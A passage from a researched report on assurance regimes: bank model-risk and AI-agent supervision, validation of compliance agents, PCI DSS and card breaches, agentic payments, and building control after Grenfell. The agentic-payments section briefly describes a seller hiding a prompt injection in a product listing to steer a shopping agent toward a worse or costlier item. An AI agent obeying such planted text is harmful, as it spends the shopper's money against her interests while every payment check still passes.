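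The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. For an agent that interviews credit applicants, a bank is expected to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complains that this leaves bankers to answer the hardest questions themselves. The complaint is fair, although guidance designed for numerical estimates would have suited agents poorly.

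In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published model risk principles in 2023 that took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, and it asks banks to consider similar controls for important systems that run on fixed rules. It made no exception for generative AI. An agent that writes a loan recommendation could therefore count as a model in Britain but fall outside the US guidance.

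### What examiners ask about agents

In April the American agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request lets regulators collect evidence before they write any rules. It was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies had probably still not issued it by mid-November, since the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) omits it from a list of the year's regulatory steps. The FDIC published its own request that mentions agents, but that request concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

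By June, examiners were already asking about "kill switches" and about how banks keep AI systems within their authorised limits, according to CNA's sources. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

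The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Federal agencies now use that term for AI under an executive order. An examiner can place each use of AI in one of four tiers according to seven factors, including how serious its decisions are, whether anyone can reverse them and how much the AI does without a person. The top tier includes real-time credit decisions, and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier lower, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

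The OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. If a bank raised an invoice agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the risk would rise even though the model had not changed. The OCC also accepts that validation at one point in time may not be enough for systems that give different answers to similar prompts or change when a supplier updates them.

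The framework is still far from an assurance requirement. It creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

### Kaufman Rossin's validation of Bretton AI

Bretton AI sells agents that do compliance work for banks and financial technology firms. The agents check who customers are, look for signs of money laundering and compare names with government sanctions lists. Kaufman Rossin, an American accounting and advisory firm, has validated the agents, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The review covered much of what a bank's own validators would examine: the agents' conceptual soundness, accuracy and stability, whether someone can trace how an agent reached a decision,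 and how Bretton monitors the agents and manages changes to them. Kaufman Rossin also compared Bretton's approach with industry practice and regulatory guidance.

Bretton's agents combine a large language model with fixed rules and output formats, and a human must review their work before any final decision. Jason Chorlins, a principal at Kaufman Rossin, said that this design balances the model's analytical ability with the control that regulated work requires. The design very likely also made the validation easier, though he did not say so.

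For example, when a payee's name matches one on a sanctions list, the language model reads the file and drafts a recommendation to clear or escalate the payment. A fixed rule might block any clearance when the dates of birth also match. Validators can test that rule exhaustively because the same input always gives the same result. If the model's output must be either "clear" or "escalate", with a reason and a source for each fact, validators can count errors across hundreds of cases without interpreting free text. Human review limits the damage from a wrong recommendation and produces a record of how often experienced staff disagree with the agent.

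The language model's part is harder to validate. Validators can compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones, but a missed sanctions match may never come to light, so they need test cases with known answers. As with an auditor's sample of invoices, a clean result does not rule out errors. If the test contains 300 true matches, an agent that misses 1% of true matches would still escalate all 300 about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to the version they tested.

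A human reviewer helps little if the review is a formality. Suppose an agent wrongly recommends clearing 50 true matches among 10,000 alerts. A reviewer who reads each file might catch 45 of them, while one who has learned to trust the agent might catch five, even though the agent's error rate is the same in both cases. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, reviewers under the OCC's framework need the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the system proposes, and clicking a button may not count as oversight.

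Kaufman Rossin is a separate firm, so its validators are more independent of Bretton than a bank's in-house validators are of the bank. But outsiders have learned little from the validation. The Paypers' account is based on Bretton's announcement and gives no error rates, sample sizes or list of faults. There is also no published pass mark, whereas a certificate against a standard such as AIUC-1 would have one.

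A bank that buys the agents would need the full report and would then need to run its own tests. For the vendor models that the April guidance does cover, the agencies expect a bank to understand the design, monitor the results and evaluate any changes made to suit its business. The same approach makes sense for Bretton's agents, because each bank has its own customers, policies and reviewers, and Kaufman Rossin can't have tested the agents with all of them.

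## Card payments: a private standard enforced by contract

Any shop that accepts cards has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card numbers and related data. Few laws require this. The requirement comes from a chain of contracts that starts with Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks. The networks also decide how the shop must prove its compliance and what happens after a breach, and they are now extending their rules to purchases that AI agents make.

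### From the network to the shop

Five card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006 to maintain the standard. The Council writes the rules, qualifies assessors and validates security products, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It leaves enforcement to the networks, as its chief technology officer explained in PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

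A shop receives its card payments through a bank called an acquirer, which collects the money from the customers' banks, called issuers. To join Visa's network, the acquirer accepts Visa's operating rules and becomes responsible to Visa for the shops it signs up. Its contract with each shop requires the shop to comply too. A shop that refuses can be charged monthly fees and eventually lose the ability to take cards. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2022) extends the duty to comply to anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data or has access to it, including the payment processors that work for shops.

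The standard has 12 key requirements, such as encrypting card data on public networks, installing security patches and giving each employee a separate login. Version 3.2.1, which was in force until March 2024, broke these down into 79 controls and 252 more detailed requirements. A company complies only if it meets every requirement that applies to it, though it may sometimes use a substitute control when it has a good technical or business reason.

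### Who needs an outside assessor

Most merchants assess themselves by filling in a questionnaire, which a company officer signs. A web shop that hands its whole payment page to a processor answers a few dozen questions, while one that stores card numbers answers more than 200. Merchants with internet-facing systems usually also need a quarterly scan by a Council-approved vendor.

The stricter rules apply to Level 1 merchants, which handle more than 6 million card transactions a year (Vijayan, 2015). They need a full report every year, normally from a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA). The QSA reads the company's policies, interviews staff, checks settings on a sample of machines and records whether each requirement is in place. Visa also accepts a report from a large merchant's internal auditors if an officer signs it.

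Acquirers and business customers usually see only a short attestation of compliance. For example, the business software company SAP offers customers its *Unified Gateway and Unified Outbound Gateway 2026 PCI DSS AOC Report* (2026), which attests that two of its services comply with version 4.0.1 of the standard. A shop that uses these services still has to secure its own systems.

To become a QSA company, a security firm signs an agreement with the Council, carries insurance and shows relevant experience. Its assessors take the Council's training, pass an exam and requalify every year. The Council reviews samples of their reports. If a firm's reports are poor, the Council can put it into remediation, which is marked on the Council's public list. It can remove a firm that does not improve. The Council does for QSAs roughly what an accreditation body does for laboratories, but it also writes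 the standard that QSAs apply.

The merchant chooses and pays the QSA. The QSA's firm may also sell the merchant security products and advice if it follows the Council's independence rules, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients. The public learns less about QSAs than about auditors, since the Council publishes nothing like the PCAOB's reports on faulty audits.

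### What happens after a breach

A merchant that discovers a theft of card data has to tell its acquirer and usually has to hire a forensic investigator from the Council's list. The firm that assessed the merchant cannot take the job. The investigator finds out how the thieves got in and reports to the networks as well as to the merchant. The report template in Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2010) also has a separate section on whether the company complied with PCI DSS.

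Penalties then pass down the chain of contracts. One example is Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor that lost data on about 130 million cards. An assessor had certified Heartland in April 2008, according to the company's *Statement from Heartland Payment Systems* (2009), and Heartland disclosed the breach the following January. In March, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors and put it on probation. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009) reports that Visa fined the banks that sponsored Heartland in its network and let card issuers recover part of their losses from acquirers. The sponsoring banks could then seek the money from Heartland under their own contracts. Heartland passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May, according to *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa’s List*, by the pseudonymous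 blogger Dissent (2009).

Contracts let the networks act within weeks, without waiting for a court or a regulator. They also let Visa both write the rules and decide who has broken them. Genesco, an American shoe retailer, sued Visa in 2013 to recover more than $13 million that Visa had collected through Genesco's banks after a data breach. Genesco argued that Visa had no reasonable basis for finding it non-compliant. The parties settled, so no court decided the point.

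### Target in 2013

Target, one of the largest American retailers, had recently been certified when thieves stole data on some 40 million of its customers' cards. Its finance chief told the Senate that the company's systems had been "certified as compliant" in September 2013, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. The thieves entered the network on 12 November that year.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation. The thieves sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor, and stole the login it used for billing and project management on Target's network. From there they reached the tills, and installed malware on a few in mid-November and on most by the end of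 the month. The malware copied card details from each till's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted.

On 30 November the thieves installed a second program to move the data out of the network. Target's intrusion detection software sent urgent alerts about the program that day and again when the thieves updated it on 2 and 3 December. The security team did not react and had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put the company's reported costs at $248 million.

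Some of the weaknesses probably existed in September. PCI DSS called for two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. Target rarely asked small contractors for it, but Fazio's login was for a billing system outside the payment network. An assessor who accepted that the billing system and the payment network were separate had little reason to examine that login. The Senate staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. If so, the boundary of the assessment was in the wrong place.

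A better assessment in September might not have prevented the rest. An assessor can confirm that the alarms work and that someone is assigned to read them, but can't confirm how the team will respond to an alert two months later.

Target later told its shareholders that the networks' forensic investigator had claimed Target was not compliant at the time of the breach. The investigator's report is not public, so it is unclear which requirements Target had failed, or for how long. Two banks sued the security firm they believed had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case.

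The same thing happened at other retailers. Visa's *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (2015) reported that most of the large American merchants in its review of breaches had completed their PCI DSS validation before they were breached. By the time of the breach, their systems no longer matched what the assessor had examined. Vijayan points out that just adding a server or a new program can put a certified company out of compliance.

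### How many companies stay compliant all year

In 2023, the latest year with a published figure, 14.3% of organisations fully met the standard at an interim check, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). The share had been 55.4% in 2016 and 32.4% in 2022. Nearly all of the organisations had passed an earlier annual assessment. Staff from six assessor firms made the interim checks some months before the next annual assessment, which gave clients time to fix any faults. Verizon, itself a QSA company, combined its own data with those of the other five firms.

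The sample is small. The published percentages are consistent with 11 of 34 organisations being compliant in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. The fall is about twice its standard error, so part of it could be due to chance. Verizon also suspects that the move to version 4.0 of the standard took up much of companies' time. The clients of six assessor firms may not resemble other companies, and Verizon does not claim that they do.

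The 14.3% also makes security look worse than it probably was. In 2023 the average organisation lacked only 4.5% of the required controls. In 2019 it had lacked 7.7%, though 27.9% of organisations had been fully compliant, so by 2023 fewer companies were perfect but the average one was closer to it. Perfection is hard to reach with so many requirements. If a company had a 1% chance of failing each of the 252, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be

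0.99^252 ≈ 0.08

or 8%.

Companies were better at maintaining controls that work automatically once installed. Encryption of data in transit was fully in place at 90.5% of organisations, but regular security testing at only 47.6%. The most common fault, found at 38.5% of organisations, was in the vulnerability scans that companies must run and document every quarter.

### Was any breached company compliant?

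Two months after Heartland disclosed its breach, Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach, according to Computerworld's *Visa post-breach criticism PCI standard misplaced*. Information Security Buzz reported that Verizon made a similar claim in 2017 about all the card breaches it had investigated. A blogger in Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called Visa's position a "clever get-out", since certification covers only the moment of the audit.

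The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works. The standard has hundreds of requirements, so an investigator who spends weeks on a company's systems will probably find one that the company failed to meet, whether or not that failure let the thieves in. The investigator also knows that a theft occurred, so logs that nobody read beforehand look like a violation, though an assessor on a routine visit might have accepted them.

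Coincidence alone is a poor explanation for Verizon's version. In 2016, 55.4% of the companies in its data passed their interim checks. If breaches were unrelated to compliance, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant was 0.446^10, or about 1 in 3,200. At the 2023 pass rate, the chance would be 21%. Verizon also found lower compliance among breached companies on 10 of the 12 key requirements, which is better evidence that the controls protect card data. But it compared forensic investigations with routine assessments. A fair test would also send forensic investigators to similar companies that had not been breached.

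An acquirer or customer who relies on a certificate needs to know how often certified companies suffer breaches compared with similar uncertified ones. Neither Visa's claim nor Verizon's includes this comparison. Target would count as a certified company in it, even if the investigator was right that Target had fallen out of compliance by November.

### An agent buys a toy car

Suppose a shopper in London tells an AI agent to buy a wooden toy car for a two-year-old, for no more than £30 including delivery. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes several ways to handle such a payment. One plausible sequence follows.

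1. **Linking the card.** The shopper adds her card to the agent's service. Her bank checks that she is the cardholder by asking for two independent proofs, such as her phone and her fingerprint. UK and EU rules call this strong customer authentication. The card network then gives the agent a token, a substitute number that works only for that agent, so the agent never holds the real card number.
2. **Giving consent.** The shopper approves a record of what the agent may do, called a mandate. It allows one toy, costing at most £30, before Saturday. She can ask to confirm the final basket or let the agent buy without asking her again.
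3. **Identifying the agent.** The agent finds a car for £22 plus £4 delivery. Before the shop deals with the agent, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the agent is registered with the payment scheme.
4. **Checking the limit.** The shop sends the token and the £26 total through its acquirer to the card network and the shopper's bank. They check that the token is valid, that this agent may use it and that £26 is within the limit. The bank also checks her credit and looks for signs of fraud before it approves the payment.
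5. **Settlement.** The shop sends the car, and a day or two later her bank pays the acquirer, which pays the shop after fees. Nobody checks the agent again at this stage.

As with the invoice agent, the spending limit is much stronger if something outside the model enforces it, here the card network or the bank. Some services instead give the agent a prepaid wallet, which caps the loss at the balance.

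Banks also have to adapt their fraud checks. A burst of payments within seconds usually suggests a stolen card, but an agent may legitimately pay that quickly when it orders from several shops. Freshfields suggests banks could look at the agent's identity and the customer's original instruction before blocking the payments.

### What the protocols verify

Several technology firms and card networks published rules for such purchases in 2025. The table is based on *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). GLEIF oversees a system of identifiers for companies and proposes its own credentials for agents, so it has a stake in the subject.

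| Scheme | Main mechanism |
|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Card payments by agents, and a way for shops to recognise trusted agents |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Card tokens for agents and a record of what the user authorised |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Mandates for one confirmed purchase or for later purchases under rules the user has set |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout inside ChatGPT, with the user delegating the payment |

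Visa's and Mastercard's schemes have handled real purchases since December 2025, according to GLEIF. Google designed AP2 to prove that the agent had authority, let the shop verify what the user wanted, and establish who is responsible for fraud or error. Either the bank or the shopper could use such a record to show that she had approved a limit of £30, not £40.

None of this shows that the agent chose well. Suppose the car's small wheels come off easily and its label says it is unsuitable for children under three. The shopper consented, the agent is genuine and £26 is below the limit, so every check passes. A bank could compare the purchase with her instruction, as Freshfields suggest, but it would need to know about the label to spot the problem. A dishonest seller could also hide a prompt injection in a product listing to steer the agent towards a worse or more expensive car. If this worked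 and the price stayed under £30, the payment would look the same to the bank.

Registration can also go out of date. GLEIF expects firms to create many single-task agents and to have to issue and revoke their authority often, sometimes on the fly. Waiting for an outside body to approve each change could be too slow, so the firm would probably have to issue many of the credentials itself. A shop would then need a way to trace the agent to a company it can hold responsible.

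### Who pays for a bad purchase

In Britain, a payment firm generally has to bear the loss when a customer did not authorise a payment. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that agents complicate this rule because a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not approved any particular purchase. The law firm expects that regulators may assess authorisation in two stages, asking first whether the user gave the agent authority and then whether each payment stayed within it. The toy car would pass both stages at £26 but fail the second at £36, in which case the firm that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility.

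Authentication is a related difficulty. An agent has no fingerprint, and if the bank asked the shopper for hers at every purchase, it would defeat the purpose of the agent. Both law firms suggest using tokens, limited in time and scope, to prove that she authenticated herself earlier. According to Freshfields, no current rule explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a person.

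Freshfields looks to Britain's rules on authorised push payment fraud for a hint of how regulators might divide the losses. In this kind of fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The customer's payment firm must reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money pays half of the reimbursement. If the same rule covered an agent that a fake shop had tricked into transferring £600, each firm would pay £300. On a £100,000 fraud, each firm would pay £42,500, and the rule would not cover the remaining £15,000.

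The analogy has limits. The fraud rule covers bank transfers, but the shopper bought the toy car by card, so the card networks' own dispute procedures would apply. The rule also wouldn't help someone whose agent had bought the wrong thing from a genuine shop by mistake, because that isn't fraud. The 50:50 split gives both payment firms a reason to stop fraud, since the sending firm can question the payment and the receiving firm can close the criminal's account. But the developer of an easily deceived agent pays nothing under the split, even though it may be best placed to prevent the next loss. Pinsent Masons raise the possibility of making developers responsible when the weakness was in the agent's software.

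According to *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, payment firms can refuse to reimburse most customers who were grossly negligent, but it is unclear whether handing a payment to an agent affects that test. UK Finance wants technology companies to carry some of the responsibility, but says banks may struggle to secure this by contract because they have little bargaining power with large technology firms. It supports "know your agent" checks and more flexible authentication rules, but opposes new guidance on agents as premature.

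Regulators have since sounded more willing to act. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated accountability rules may be needed. Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, said accountability must remain clear but warned that traditional rule-making alone will not keep pace. The authority is set to reconsider which firms it regulates as a result of a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Pinsent Masons expects that any new rules could require shops to check an agent's authority and let consumers pause an agent or contest what it bought.

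## Building control in England before and after the Grenfell fire

Building control is the system for checking building work in England against the Building Regulations, the national legal standards for structure, fire safety, drainage and much else. Builders choose the inspector for most of this work, just as merchants choose the firm that checks their card security. They do so even though the inspector acts as a public regulator and the people who later live in the building have no say in the choice.

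### Plans, site visits and a certificate

Suppose a developer submits detailed plans for a four-storey block of flats. An inspector checks them against the regulations, many of which specify an outcome but not how to achieve it. External walls, for instance, must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Government guidance describes ways to meet this requirement, but a design can follow the guidance and still break the law, so the inspector has to use judgement.

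During construction the inspector visits the site at stages such as the foundations, the drains and the fire protection, ideally before later work hides them. The inspector largely decides how many visits to make. In 2012 and 2013 the government dropped several of the stages at which builders had to notify the council. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the Grenfell Tower fire, heard of standard houses and extensions that inspectors saw only at completion, when the structural defects were already hidden.

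At the end the inspector issues a completion certificate, which in law is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work complies. The inspector has taken reasonable steps to check the work and does not guarantee the workmanship. The client, designers and contractors remain responsible for compliance, although the panel found that many treat building control as the main safeguard.

### Competition after 1984

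The Building Act 1984 allowed private firms, known as approved inspectors, to provide this public service. A builder that hired one sent the council an initial notice, and the firm then checked the plans and the site instead of the council. Only the council could take enforcement action. If a builder refused to fix a breach, the approved inspector had to hand the job back to the council, a step the industry calls a reversion.

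The National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes, was the only approved inspector from 1986 until others could register in 1997. Many builders then moved to private firms for speed and flexible terms. Councils needed the fees, so their inspectors also had to win and keep clients. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry later found that many clients, contractors and architects regarded building control mainly as a source of advice and assistance.

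Approved inspectors are now called registered building control approvers. About 80 of them compete with the building control departments of nearly 250 local authorities.

### What the Inquiry found about the inspector

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment, and within a few hours engulfed almost the whole building. The fire killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's official response to the Inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report*.

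The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and its own building control department, not an approved inspector, checked the refurbishment. In its final report of September 2024, the Inquiry found that the department had failed to ensure that the design complied with the regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. The surveyor in charge was overworked, lacked the training for such a complex project and did not understand the risks of the cladding panels. He issued the completion certificate in July 2016.

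Competition from private inspectors can explain this failure only indirectly. The Inquiry argued that competing for work had given councils a conflict of interest much like that of approved inspectors. But in Kensington, the surveyor's workload and training, and the council's role as both owner and inspector of the tower, explain at least as much of the failure.

### Certificates that covered less than they seemed to

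Architects and inspectors rarely test building products themselves, so they rely on other people's certificates and test reports. The cladding panels at Grenfell, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into trays called cassettes, and at Grenfell they used cassettes. Behind the panels was foam insulation, mostly Celotex RS5000 with some Kingspan K15.

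For buildings over 18 metres, the official guidance offered two main routes. A designer could use insulation "of limited combustibility" behind an outer surface that met a fire rating called Class 0, or rely on a large-scale test, in which a laboratory builds a sample of the whole wall, several metres high, and lights a fire at its base. Neither foam was of limited combustibility, so both needed the large-scale test, and a pass applied only to the exact combination of materials tested.

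| Document | Evidence behind it | What a reader could easily conclude |
|---|---|---|
| British Board of Agrément (BBA) certificate for Reynobond 55, 2008 | Tests on a riveted panel and on a fire-retardant version, but not a much worse result for cassettes, which Arconic had not disclosed | Every standard panel, cassettes included, met Class 0 |
| Building Research Establishment (BRE) report on a wall with Celotex RS5000, 2014 | One test, which the wall passed with the help of fire-resisting boards that BRE left out of the report | The foam was suitable for tall buildings generally |
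| Kingspan's large-scale test of K15, 2005 | One wall, with foam made to a recipe that Kingspan changed the next year | The K15 on sale years later had passed |

The Inquiry found that all three manufacturers had deliberately misled the market, though Arconic denies misleading any certifier. Failures by the certifiers and testers made the deception easier. The Inquiry blamed the BBA's incompetence and its readiness to accommodate customers, and found that BRE's testing lacked scientific rigour.

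Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the body that represents council inspectors, wrongly accepted K15 as a material of limited combustibility in a 2009 certificate. According to the law firm Beale & Co, the Inquiry found LABC vulnerable to manipulation because it did not apply its own processes rigorously. The firm also reports that NHBC, the largest private inspector, had failed to keep its building control work free from commercial pressure.

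UKAS, the national accreditation body, was responsible for checking the BBA and BRE. The Inquiry found that UKAS had relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed and had not always followed up the weaknesses it found. UKAS checks samples of a certifier's work, so a misleading certificate can go undetected through years of successful assessments if it is never in the sample.

The Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator should certify products itself. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) rejects this because it would give the regulator its own conflict of interest. The government proposes instead to license certifiers, strengthen UKAS's oversight and let a national regulator demand test results. In November, it was still considering responses to these proposals, according to *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026), an update by the law firm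 Thomson Snell & Passmore. More than nine years after the fire, reform of product certification is well behind reform of building control.

### The regime for higher-risk buildings

Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who later chaired the independent panel, reviewed the system soon after the fire. In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) argued that clients should not be able to choose their own regulator. The Building Safety Act 2022 ended that choice only for higher-risk buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain two or more homes. During design and construction, the category also includes hospitals and care homes of that height.

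The Act created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR), the only building control body for these buildings. If the developer now plans a 20-storey block, it must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor, who share legal duties with the client, so the project has named duty-holders from the start. Fire safety first comes up at the planning stage, called gateway one, and the next two gateways are harder to pass.

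At gateway two the developer submits the detailed design and explains how it meets the regulations. Construction cannot start until the BSR approves the design. The BSR assembles a team that can include building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers. Inspectors must now register and show that they are competent for the type of building they check, whether they work for the BSR, a council or a private firm.

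During construction, change control rules require the contractor to log every change to the approved design. The contractor must notify the BSR of more serious changes and wait 14 days before making them. Major changes, such as adding a storey, need fresh approval, which can take six weeks. A contractor that wanted to replace the approved cladding with a more flammable product would have to go to the BSR first.

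The duty-holders also keep a digital record, known as the golden thread, of the design, materials and changes, and hand it over to whoever will run the building. At gateway three the BSR checks the finished work and the documents, and residents can't move in until it issues a completion certificate. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes this final approval as a test of an organisation's record-keeping.

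Once people live in the building, an accountable person, usually the owner or landlord, must manage the risks of fire spread and structural failure. They explain how in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the building is safe enough. For example, they might argue that a fire would take at least an hour to spread beyond the flat where it starts. That depends on the walls, the front door and the seals around pipes, so the evidence would include test results for the doors and a recent survey of their condition. If the survey finds that residents have replaced 15 fire doors with ordinary ones, the argument fails until someone installs fire doors again.

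The Act also requires duty-holders to report serious safety occurrences during construction and afterwards. Missing fire seals throughout a tower would count if they could endanger many lives, even before anyone is hurt. The duty-holder must notify the BSR as soon as practicable and send a full report within ten days.

### What the gateways cost in time

The regulations give the BSR 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new higher-risk building, and eight weeks for work on an existing one or for a gateway three application. Applicants can agree to a longer period, and most have had to wait much longer. In July 2025 the wait at gateway two averaged 36 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026). A House of Lords committee warned that the delays were making tall blocks less viable and leaving residents of unsafe buildings waiting longer for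 repairs.

The latest figures, in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), cover the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The table compares them with the statutory periods.

| Application | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Statutory period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 40 (95%) | 20 weeks | 12 weeks for new buildings |
| Remediation of existing buildings | 122 | 113 (93%) | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
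| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 199 (91%) | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 21 | 18 (86%) | 20 weeks | 8 or 12 weeks |
| Gateway three, all types | 42 | 31 (74%) | 21 weeks | 8 weeks |

Remediation applications, such as those to replace dangerous cladding, still take four times the statutory period, partly because of a backlog of old cases. Applications from 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks.

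The approval process has improved most for new buildings. In August 2025 the BSR set up an innovation unit, with its own inspectors and engineers, to handle these applications. The BSR also gave applicants account managers and sent batches of other cases to outside experts. Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%* (2026) reported that the median time to approve a new building fell from 43 weeks to 22 over the following year, while the approval rate rose from 39% to 91%.

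The BSR cleared its backlog more slowly than planned. It had aimed to decide 77 of 91 older new-build cases by the end of November 2025 but had decided only 29 by the 24th, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025). Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026) reported that only three of these "legacy" cases remained by late February 2026, but that the BSR had also moved 18 cases into a new category for complex cases.

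The approval rates also overstate how often applications succeed, because they exclude those that the BSR finds invalid or that applicants withdraw, as the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* notes for new buildings. Between May and August 2026 the BSR made 340 decisions and approved 82%, but another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn, according to the trade body FIS (2026). Including those lowers the approval rate to 44%, or about 279 of 640. For internal refurbishment, the equivalent rate is about 30%. Some of these applicants will have reapplied successfully, so the share of projects eventually approved is higher.

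As with the Big Four's inspection results, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. Developers may be submitting better designs now that they know what the BSR expects. Account managers also help applicants repair weak applications that the BSR would once have rejected. This saves time, but it brings the regulator closer to the advisory role that the Inquiry criticised. The BSR is also under pressure to approve homes quickly, though its acting chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, has promised that speed will not compromise safety.

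Faster approval does not always lead to faster building. By November the BSR had approved 24,833 homes on which work had not started, slightly more than were under construction. No new building approved at gateway two had yet reached final assessment at gateway three, so there was no finished new tower by which to judge the regime. Early gateway three decisions, mostly for internal works, were also taking longer. The average decision took 16 weeks between May and July, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* (2026), and the median approval took 21 weeks in the next period.

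The government took the BSR out of the Health and Safety Executive in January 2026 and plans to turn it into a single construction regulator, but still needs legislation to do so. The housing ministry (MHCLG) proposed an easier procedure for urgent repairs in *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control*. The panel suggested that a separate national body could take over decisions on higher-risk buildings from the BSR, which also oversees the whole building control system.

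### Should clients choose their inspector?

Most building work is outside the higher-risk regime, so the developer of the four-storey block can still choose between the council and a private firm. The main argument against this is that it gives firms an incentive to check less. Suppose one firm charges £2,400 for the eight visits a proper check of the block needs, and a rival offers four visits for £1,200. The developer gets a valid certificate either way, while the buyers of the flats bear most of the risk from the missing visits. The first firm then loses work unless it cuts its visits too.

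The panel heard that clients press for fewer visits, and that some private firms may delay handing a bad job back to the council because they fear losing the client. Low fees have also weakened the firms. When companies such as the Assent Group closed, councils suddenly had to take over their unfinished projects. The panel concluded that nobody designing the system from scratch would let duty-holders choose their own regulator.

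Supporters of letting developers choose their inspector can point to the shortage of inspectors. England is already about 2,000 short, and another 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035. Private firms filled the gaps that councils left, and they often pay inspectors more. A monopoly can also be slow, as the BSR's applicants found in 2025, when they could not take their applications elsewhere. Public employment does not guarantee independence either, since the surveyor at Grenfell worked for the council that owned the building.

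A firm that both inspects a new house and provides its warranty has a financial reason to find defects, because it may have to pay for them later. The panel accepted this in principle, but it also heard that some providers make their money on the warranty, sell building control cheaply alongside it and use one visit for both purposes, so nobody challenges the first inspector's judgement.

There is little evidence on how much harm client choice does. The panel relied largely on visits, meetings and written submissions, and its chair had already opposed client choice in 2018. The panel found that existing data do not reliably record inspections or their outcomes, so nobody can use them to compare defects in buildings checked by councils with those in similar buildings checked by private firms. The argument about incentives is still persuasive, because clients can see an inspection's price and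 speed much more easily than its quality.

The panel proposes that clients no longer choose who inspects their projects, though private inspection would continue. Larger public bodies would assign each project to a council or private inspector according to risk, competence and capacity. During a transition, builders could state a preference, but the public body would decide. Standard fees and a minimum number of visits for common types of building would stop firms from competing by inspecting less. Private firms would also gain the power to order a builder to fix a breach or stop work, while prosecution would stay with public bodies.

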